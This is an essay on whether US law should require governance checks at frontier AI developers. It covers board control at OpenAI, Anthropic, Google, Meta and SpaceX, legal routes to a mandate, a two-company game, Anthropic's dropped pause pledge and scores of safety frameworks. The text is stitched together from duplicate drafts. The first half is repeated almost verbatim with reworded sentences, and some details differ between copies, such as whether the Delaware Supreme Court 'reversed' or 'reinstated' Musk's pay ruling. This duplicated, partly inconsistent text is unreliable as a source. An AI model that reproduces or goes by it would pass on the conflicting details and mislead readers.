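# Requiring Governance Checks at Frontier AI Developers by Law

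## What would a legal governance requirement for AI developers consist of?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Laws that single out these companies usually identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. A governance check is an internal arrangement that lets someone question, delay or overrule the chief executive, such as outside trustees who choose directors or a board committee that votes on model releases. Some developers have such checks, but at others a founder holds so many votes that nobody inside the company can overrule him.

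An effective check on a company's leaders will sometimes cost the company money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in 2026 that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities even when that hurt shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A rival without such a check avoids that cost, which raises the question of whether the law must impose checks on both companies. A law that did so would create a governance mandate, meaning a legal duty on a company to have a governance check. Proposals for governance mandates differ considerably in what they would require.

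### Structural, procedural and disclosure requirements

A structural requirement specifies who makes a decision. For example, a law could require every frontier developer to have a committee of independent directors, and prohibit the developer from selling any model above a set level of capability until the committee has voted to approve it.

A procedural requirement specifies what the company must do, whoever is in charge. For example, a law could require the company to hire an outside auditor, or to test before release how useful each new model would be for making biological weapons.

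A disclosure requirement makes a company give information to the public or a regulator. For example, the company might have to publish its safety framework, which is its written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Disclosure is a special case of procedure, and a duty to report accidents to a regulator could go under either heading. Disclosure deserves its own name because a pure disclosure rule lets the company adopt any policy it likes, as long as it publishes that policy.

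Suppose the law requires a developer to test its models, undergo an outside audit and publish a safety framework, and the developer's chief executive is a founder with 80% of the votes. His staff test a new model and get a worrying result. The auditor writes a critical report, and the company publishes a summary. The founder reads all of it and orders the release anyway. The company has complied with the law, and nobody inside it could have stopped him. If the framework had prohibited the release, he could have rewritten it the week before and published the new version.

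A procedural rule can include a prohibition, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a given test, and that does bind the founder. But a regulator or court has to enforce the ban, and it has to learn of a violation in time. The people who judged whether the model failed were also probably the founder's employees. Disclosure rules have some force too, because they give staff, investors and legislators information to act on. Neither kind of rule, however, gives a second person inside the company the power to block the founder's decision.

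### What boards, committees and auditors do

Most structural proposals use parts that large companies already have. In a 2023 account of its own structure, Anthropic described the usual arrangement in American companies, in which the board of directors selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and have the exclusive right to sue them for breach of their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Anthropic concluded that all the main accountability mechanisms in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

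People outside the company have no vote in its governance, though a dangerous model might harm them. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors balance a stated public purpose against returns to investors. This widens what the directors may consider, but it does not let the public remove them.

An independent director is a board member with no employment, business or family tie to the company or its controller, as defined by the applicable rule. A director whose salary depends on the chief executive is badly placed to vote for the executive's dismissal. It is less clear how far independence helps when a founder controls the board's election. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that the board assigns one subject, such as pay, accounts or risk. A board risk committee oversees the company's risks, but its power depends on its terms of reference, and many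 committees can only make recommendations.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, noted that people use "internal audit" loosely for any audit a company does on itself. In corporate governance, he explained, the term means a specific unit that evaluates the company's risk management, controls and governance, is separate from senior management, and reports to the board. He placed it in the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and release models, which have primary responsibility for the risks. The second line would be specialists, in safety or security for example, who support and challenge those teams. Internal audit would be the third line, and it would tell the board whether the other two are doing what the board believes they are doing.

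Schuett argued that an internal audit unit could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Internal audit informs the board but cannot stop anything itself, so it is a check only where the board can act on what it learns.

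In an external audit, an outside organisation judges the company against criteria fixed in advance. Usually, an accounting firm checks a company's accounts against an accounting standard. Schuett also counted METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, as an external auditor, though METR does not see itself as one. Auditing is harder for AI because model evaluators mostly lack settled standards like those accountants use.

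### Who can overrule the chief executive at each developer

The arrangements at the leading developers differ widely, and several changed during 2026.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can replace a majority of the directors, who can dismiss him.

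On most other matters, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and any four of them decide how to cast it. The 2023 account also mentioned "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read the filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders, whom the Trust is supposed to check, can overrule it if the employees vote with them.

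SpaceX is at the other extreme. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes a passage from the company's listing documents under which only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Musk held over 82% of the votes when SpaceX listed in June (Digital Journal, *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'*, 2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a scholar of corporate governance at Harvard, told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon. Usually the board decides whether to remove the chief executive, he said, and a controlling shareholder relies on his power to replace the board. Other experts cautioned that the provision's full effect would depend on the company's founding documents.

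Meta follows the usual pattern Bebchuk described. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and his super-voting shares gave him roughly 60% of the votes as of 2025. The board has the formal power to dismiss him, but he could then elect a new one. Pressure from other shareholders has had little effect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings.

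Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whom the board can dismiss. The co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the shareholder votes in 2025, enough to choose the board.

At OpenAI no founder has voting control. Under the restructuring of October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace the directors of the operating company. The two boards had nearly the same members at the time, which makes it harder for one to supervise the other. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In July it added the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince to its boards, with a listing possible in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). A listing could bring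 another change of structure.

| Developer and chief executive | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people | Stock-market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | The board of the operating company | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation (terms of October 2025) | Private; confidential filing in June 2026 |
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | The board of seven | The Trust, for four seats; stockholders for the other three, with the co-founders casting 50.1% | On Nasdaq since November 2026 |
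| Google (Sundar Pichai, at Alphabet) | Alphabet's board | Stockholders, with Page and Brin casting just over half the votes (2025) | Listed |
| Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | The board, formally | Zuckerberg, with roughly 60% of the votes (2025) | Listed |
| xAI, under SpaceX (Elon Musk) | Holders of Class B shares, in practice Musk | Musk, with over 82% of the votes (June 2026) | Listed since June 2026 |

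A structural mandate would therefore affect some developers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a body that could in principle remove the chief executive against his will, so a statute might do little more than stop them from abolishing it. At Meta and SpaceX, the same statute would take power away from Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

### The legal routes

A governance requirement can attach to a company in at least five ways.

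- A statute can impose the duty directly. Congress did this in 2010, when it made board risk committees compulsory for large American bank holding companies.
- A regulator can write the duty into a licence, so that the company must keep to it in order to go on operating. This needs a licensing regime to exist in the first place. Nuclear power has one.
- A stock exchange can make it a rule for listed companies. Nasdaq requires most of them to have a majority of independent directors, for instance.
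- An enforcement agency can obtain it in a settlement. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, settled a privacy case with Facebook in 2019, the terms included an independent privacy committee on the board.
- A government can put it in its contracts. Larger US federal contracts have long obliged suppliers to run an ethics programme and a system of internal controls.

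The routes differ most in which companies they cover. A settlement binds one company, normally after something has gone wrong. A contract term binds government suppliers, and a developer that dislikes the term can give up government business. Stock exchange rules do not apply to private companies, and OpenAI was still private at the time of its July board appointments.

Exchange rules also have a large exemption. Nasdaq excuses a "controlled company" from several of its independence requirements, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over its board. As KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* recounted, the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It is an odd result. The Trust exists to make the board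 more independent of the company's leaders, and its power over the board is what frees the company from an ordinary rule with the same aim. (The exemption does not extend to the audit committee, whose members must be independent in any case.)

That leaves statutes and licences as the routes that could cover every developer. A structural requirement would almost certainly have to be federal to reach all five, because American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs, including the powers of its directors, to the law of the state where it is incorporated. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and SpaceX in Texas. California or New York could require a developer doing business there to test its models and publish the results, but either would face a much harder legal fight if it tried to redesign the board of a Texas company. Delaware could lose companies if it imposed a structural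 requirement on its own. Musk moved Tesla from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court voided his $56 billion pay package, a ruling that Delaware's Supreme Court later reversed.

### Necessary and sufficient

Supporters of a mandate often combine two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that checks will last only if the law requires them, because developers under competitive pressure will otherwise weaken or drop them. The second is that a legal requirement is enough to make checks work, so that once the law requires a committee or an auditor, somebody will actually restrain the executives.

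Anthropic's Trust, which no law required, is some evidence that a legal requirement is unnecessary. In 2023 the company promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and it later announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had fulfilled that promise. The arrangement then survived a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). I would not put great weight on this yet, if only because the listing is weeks old and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, which it can pay for only by selling a great deal of AI. A better test would be whether the Trust's directors could block something expensive and keep their powers afterwards.

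## What would a legal governance requirement for AI developers consist of?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Laws that single out frontier developers usually identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. A governance check is an internal arrangement that lets someone question, delay or overrule the chief executive, such as outside trustees who choose directors or a board committee that votes on model releases. Some developers have such checks. At others, a founder holds so many votes that nobody inside the company can overrule him.

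A check that works will sometimes cost the company money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in 2026 that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities even when that hurt shareholders in the near term. A rival without the check avoids that cost. If one developer accepts checks on its leaders and a rival does not, must the law impose them on both? Such a law would create a governance mandate, a legal duty for a company to have a governance check. Proposals for governance mandates differ considerably in what they would require.

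### Structural, procedural and disclosure requirements

A structural requirement specifies who makes a decision. For example, a law could require every frontier developer to have a committee of independent directors, and prohibit the sale of any model above a set level of capability until the committee has voted to approve it.

A procedural requirement specifies what the company must do, whoever is in charge. For example, a law could require the company to hire an outside auditor, or to test each new model before release for its usefulness in making biological weapons.

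A disclosure requirement makes the company give information to the public or a regulator. For example, the company might have to publish its safety framework, meaning its written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Disclosure is a special case of procedure, and a duty to report accidents to a regulator could count as either. Disclosure deserves its own name because a pure disclosure rule lets the company adopt any policy it likes, as long as it publishes that policy.

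American AI statutes so far mostly require procedures and disclosure, and a company can comply with them while one person still decides everything. Suppose a founder is chief executive of a developer and holds 80% of the votes, and the law requires testing, an outside audit and a published safety framework. His staff test a new model and get a worrying result. The auditor writes a critical report, and the company publishes a summary. The founder reads all of it and orders the release anyway. The company has done everything the law required, and no one inside it could have stopped him. If the framework had barred the release, he could have rewritten it the week before and published the new version.

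A procedural rule can include a prohibition that binds the founder, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a given test. But a regulator or court has to enforce the ban and must find out in time, and the people who judged whether the model failed were probably the founder's employees. Disclosure rules also have some force, since they give staff, investors and legislators information they can act on. Neither kind of rule, however, gives a second person inside the company the power to block a decision.

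### What boards, committees and auditors do

Most structural proposals use parts that large companies already have. In a 2023 account of its own structure, Anthropic described how American companies are ordinarily governed. The board of directors selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and have the exclusive right to sue them for breach of their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Anthropic concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

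People outside the company might bear the harm from a dangerous model, but they have no vote in how the company is governed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware legal form whose directors balance a stated public purpose against returns to investors. This form widens what directors may consider but does not let the public remove them.

An independent director is a board member with no employment, business or family tie to the company or its controller, as defined by the applicable rule. Independence matters because a director whose salary depends on the chief executive is badly placed to vote for his dismissal. It is less clear how much independence helps when a founder controls the board's election. A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board assigns one subject, such as pay, accounts or risk. A board risk committee oversees the company's risks, but its power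 depends on its terms of reference, and some committees can only make recommendations.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that people use "internal audit" loosely for any audit a company does on itself. In corporate governance, the term means a specific unit that evaluates the company's risk management, controls and governance, is independent of senior management, and reports to the board. He placed it in the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the teams that build and release models would be the first line, with primary responsibility for the risks. The second line would be specialists, in safety or security for example, who support and challenge those teams. Internal audit would be the third line, telling the board whether the other two are doing what the board believes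 they are doing.

Schuett argued that an internal audit unit could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Internal audit can inform the board but cannot stop anything itself, so it is a check only where the board can act on what it learns.

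In an external audit, an outside organisation judges the company against criteria fixed in advance. The usual example is an accounting firm checking a company's accounts against an accounting standard. Schuett also counted METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, as an external auditor, though METR does not see itself as one. External audits are difficult to apply to AI because model evaluators mostly lack the settled standards that accountants have.

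### Who can overrule the chief executive at each developer

The arrangements at the leading developers differ widely, and several changed during 2026.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before an American company sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can replace a majority of the directors, who can dismiss him.

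*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that on most other matters the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and any four of them decide how to cast it. The 2023 account also mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders, whom the Trust is supposed to check, can overrule it together with the employees.

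At SpaceX, by contrast, only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to listing documents quoted in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026). Musk was due to hold over 82% of the votes when SpaceX listed in June, according to *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (Digital Journal, 2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard corporate governance scholar, told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon, since the board usually decides whether to remove the chief executive, and a controlling shareholder relies on his power to replace the board. Other experts cautioned that the provision's full effect would depend on the company's founding documents.

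Meta follows the usual pattern Bebchuk described. Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and his super-voting shares gave him roughly 60% of the votes as of 2025. His board could formally dismiss him, but he could then elect a new board. Pressure from other shareholders has had little effect. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

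The board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, can dismiss its hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The board in turn answers to the co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together held just over half of the votes in 2025.

No founder has voting control at OpenAI. Under the October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them. The two boards had nearly the same members at the time of the restructuring, which makes it less plausible that one supervises the other. In July 2026 OpenAI added the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince to its boards, with a listing possible in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). It had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*),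 and a listing could change its structure again.

| Developer and chief executive | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people | Stock-market status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | The board of the operating company | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation (terms of October 2025) | Private as of July 2026, with a confidential filing |
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | The board of seven | The Trust, for four seats; stockholders for the other three, with the co-founders casting 50.1% | On Nasdaq since November 2026 |
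| Google (Sundar Pichai, at Alphabet) | Alphabet's board | Stockholders, with Page and Brin casting just over half the votes (2025) | Listed |
| Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | The board, formally | Zuckerberg, with roughly 60% of the votes (2025) | Listed |
| xAI, under SpaceX (Elon Musk) | Holders of Class B shares, in practice Musk | Musk, with over 82% of the votes (June 2026) | Listed since June 2026 |

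A structural mandate would therefore affect some developers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic each already have a body that could in principle remove the chief executive against his will, so a statute might do little more than stop them from abolishing it. At Meta and SpaceX, the same statute would take power away from Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

### The legal routes

A governance requirement can attach to a company in at least five ways.

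- A statute can impose the duty directly. Congress did this in 2010, when it made board risk committees compulsory for large American bank holding companies.
- A regulator can write the duty into a licence, so that the company must keep to it in order to go on operating. This needs a licensing regime to exist in the first place. Nuclear power has one.
- A stock exchange can make it a rule for listed companies. Nasdaq requires most of them to have a majority of independent directors, for instance.
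- An enforcement agency can obtain it in a settlement. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, settled a privacy case with Facebook in 2019, the terms included an independent privacy committee on the board.
- A government can put it in its contracts. Larger US federal contracts have long obliged suppliers to run an ethics programme and a system of internal controls.

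The routes differ most in whom they reach. A settlement binds one company, normally after something has gone wrong. A contract term binds suppliers to the government, and a developer that dislikes the term can give up government work. Stock exchange rules do not apply to private companies.

Exchange rules also have a large exemption. Nasdaq excuses a "controlled company" from several of its independence requirements, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It is an odd result. The Trust exists to make the board less dependent on the company's investors and leaders, and its power over the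 board is what frees the company from an ordinary independence rule. (The exemption does not extend to the audit committee, whose members must be independent in any case.)

Statutes and licences are the remaining routes that could cover every developer, and for a structural requirement it matters which government acts. American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs, including the powers of its directors, to the law of the state where it is incorporated. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and SpaceX in Texas. California or New York could require a developer doing business there to test its models and publish the results, but a state that tried to redesign the board of a company incorporated elsewhere would face a much harder legal fight. If Delaware imposed a structural requirement alone, it could lose companies. Musk moved Tesla from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court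 voided his $56 billion pay package, which the Delaware Supreme Court later reinstated. A structural requirement that reached all five developers would probably have to be federal.

### Necessary and sufficient

Supporters of a mandate often make two claims together, though either could be true without the other. The first is that a mandate is necessary for checks to last, because developers under competitive pressure will otherwise weaken or drop them, and no voluntary agreement, such as the accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026, will prevent this. The second is that a mandate is sufficient for checks to work, meaning that a committee or auditor required by law will actually restrain executives.

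Anthropic created its Trust without a law requiring it, which is some evidence that a legal requirement isn't necessary. In 2023 the company promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, became a director, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now had that majority. The arrangement then stayed in place through a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This evidence deserves modest weight so far, because the listing is only weeks old and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, which puts it under heavy pressure to sell. A better test would be a case in which the Trust's directors blocked something expensive and kept their powers afterwards.

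However, Mowshowitz reads the same filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow the development of its models only if the whole industry slows too. That condition reflects the reasoning behind a mandate, but it concerns the pace of development, not the make-up of a board. Slowing development is a large commercial sacrifice, while accepting limits on who sits on the board may be a small one until the board objects to something.

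The case of Ben & Jerry's suggests that requiring an independent board is not sufficient. The ice-cream maker had such a board to guard its social mission under Unilever's ownership. After a series of political disputes, Unilever dismissed the brand's chief executive, having "informed the Independent Board" of the change, as Fortune (2026) recounted. The board evidently could not prevent the dismissal, yet this arrangement would have met a law that required only that an independent board exist. One consumer brand proves little about AI companies, and a statute could give a board firmer powers than this one had.

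Evidence that voluntary checks weaken under competition does not show that compulsory ones restrain companies, and finding a useless committee at a regulated bank does not prove that companies would do better if left to themselves. The evidence from other industries is also uneven. Once a law covers every large bank, researchers can study whether the required committees made banks safer, but it becomes much harder to find out which banks would have kept a committee anyway.

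## Does competition erode checks that no law requires?

The claim that competitive pressure will make developers drop any check the law does not require describes a prisoner's dilemma. A small example shows what the argument assumes.

### A two-company game

Suppose two developers sell competing models, and each must decide whether to keep a committee that can delay releases. The profits in this table are only illustrative.

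| | Rival keeps its committee | Rival drops its committee |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its committee | Company 8, rival 8 | Company 4, rival 10 |
| Company drops its committee | Company 10, rival 4 | Company 5, rival 5 |

If the rival keeps its committee, the company earns 10 by dropping its own and 8 by keeping it. If the rival drops its committee, the company earns 5 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping it. Either way, the company earns more by dropping its committee. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop their committees and each earns 5, though each would have earned 8 if both had kept them.

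Now suppose a law fines any company that drops its committee. The company weighs the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected fine exceeds 2, a company does better to keep its committee whatever its rival does. With a regulator that catches only one violation in four, the fine itself has to exceed 8. If the expected fine is between 1 and 2, the likely result is one company with a committee and one without. At 1.5, for example, a company whose rival keeps its committee still gains by dropping its own (8.5 against 8), but a company whose rival has dropped its committee does better to keep its own (4 against 3.5).

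The law also has to cover both companies. If it binds only one, the other drops its committee and earns 10. The bound company earns 4, less than the 5 it would earn if neither were bound. A developer can therefore sincerely support an industry-wide rule and still oppose one that applies only to itself.

Now suppose the committee also brings the company that keeps it a benefit worth 3, because some customers prefer a careful supplier, good researchers want to work there, and the company has fewer accidents. If the rival keeps its committee, the company earns 11 by keeping its own and 10 by dropping it. If the rival drops its committee, the company earns 7 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping it. The company does better to keep the committee in both cases, so the committee survives without any law. Whether competition erodes a check therefore depends on the check's net private cost, which is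 what the company loses by having it minus what the company itself gains from it.

These calculations don't include harm to outsiders. A committee might prevent a disaster that would cost the public far more than either company earns, but both companies would still drop the committee if it cost them more than it brought in. This is the main economic reason for a mandate.

Developers also compete over many rounds. Suppose each company would permanently drop its committee if its rival did. A company that drops first then gains 2 in the current round and loses 3 in every later one, so keeping the committee is better if the company values each round's profit at more than 40% of the previous round's. The threat only works if each company can see whether the other still has its committee. It also fails if a company believes the next model may settle the race, since later rounds then count for little.

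### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest case of a developer loosening a rule and citing competition as a reason is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which one careful company pauses, others carry on, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic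 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

This is the position of the company that earns 4 in the game, but Anthropic also counts its own loss as a loss to everyone, because a developer that falls behind can do less safety research and has less influence on the others. That may be true, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in carrying on. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected rivals to undercut it, though it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

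*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened it so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If this is right, the pledge had been conditional for some time, and part of the erosion happened with that earlier change, which got much less publicity. But one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argued that the old text had clearly presented the pledge as unconditional. Williams and Freund accepted that many people had understood it that way and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

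Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if rivals did not match them. The new version starts from a lower level and promises more only in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will meet or exceed their standard, and will delay its own development until it does. It will also delay development while it is clearly in the lead. In the terms of the game, Anthropic will keep its check if its rival keeps one or if no rival is close.

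Anthropic now publishes one list of the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do and another of those it thinks the whole industry needs. The gap between the lists roughly measures what the company believes it cannot do alone. For example, the industry list includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced groups from stealing a model, at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The company's own list has no equivalent commitment. The gap tends to overstate what competition prevents, though, because a company can easily recommend something that it will have to do only if everyone else does.

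Competition was only part of the reason for the change. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said its capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but a large laboratory trial gave unclear results, and newer models were out by the time such studies finished. Some of the strictest security measures may also be impossible for any single company. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the change came during a dispute with the US Department of Defense that put a $200 million contract at risk, although a source said the timing was unrelated. A company without competitors could still have good reasons to rewrite a rule like this.

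Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It reported that it had put its third level of protection, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, into effect alone and at reasonable cost. But it gave up a promise about future safeguards that might be much more expensive. This roughly matches the game's prediction that a company keeps the checks it can afford and drops those with a high net private cost.

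### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers had already reserved the right to respond to competitors before Anthropic's rewrite. According to andreisavine's blog post *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that allowed it to lower its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind made any pause of its own conditional on industry-wide adoption. The post is a weak source, since it also wrongly claims that Meta published no safety framework. But a systematic comparison by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, supports the general point. They found that several developers measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

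With these clauses, a company threatens to match a rival's lower standard, which gives the rival a reason not to lower it, as in the repeated game. But if the rival lowers it anyway, every company with such a clause is allowed to follow, and each decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. The least careful developer can then set the standard for all of them, and that developer may never have made a promise. Stelling and colleagues listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and never published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither made the promise nor published a framework.

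Ayobami (2025) argued in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, as most supporters of a mandate do, that competing laboratories should never have the discretion to abandon their own safeguards. He cited Anthropic's escape clause, ten months before the company dropped its pledge, as evidence that safety decisions become "reactive and strategic" when companies regulate themselves. He proposed standardising risk thresholds across the industry and attaching compulsory actions to them. These requirements are procedural and would not change a company's board.

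### How strong the voluntary frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework did not mention the practice, to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

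Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Anthropic scored 49% on governance, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, and Anthropic was the only company to describe such a post in detail.

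These governance figures suggest that most developers lack checks that at least one competitor has already adopted, so the missing checks are at least feasible. The scores don't show whether companies leave them out because they are costly or because nobody has pressed for them. A low score is also not evidence of erosion, because the company may never have had the missing checks. The researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company with strong practices but a thin document would score badly, and one with a detailed document but poor follow-through would score well. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so the February 2026 rewrite does not affect the result.

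A few of their observations do concern change over time. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, had none. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. It did so without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing those results. Google likewise released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, as Ayobami noted. These lapses fit well with the idea that competition erodes voluntary checks, since each helped the company avoid a delay or embarrassment at a launch, but they might also be the result of ordinary disorganisation.

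Legal penalties for breaking a framework are still small. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and what counts as a violation is unclear, according to Stelling and colleagues. A fine of this size would matter little to Anthropic after its record share sale. In the game's terms, the expected fine is probably well below 2.

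### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone more than once in 2026, though no law required it. If the simple version of the game were right, no developer would do that.

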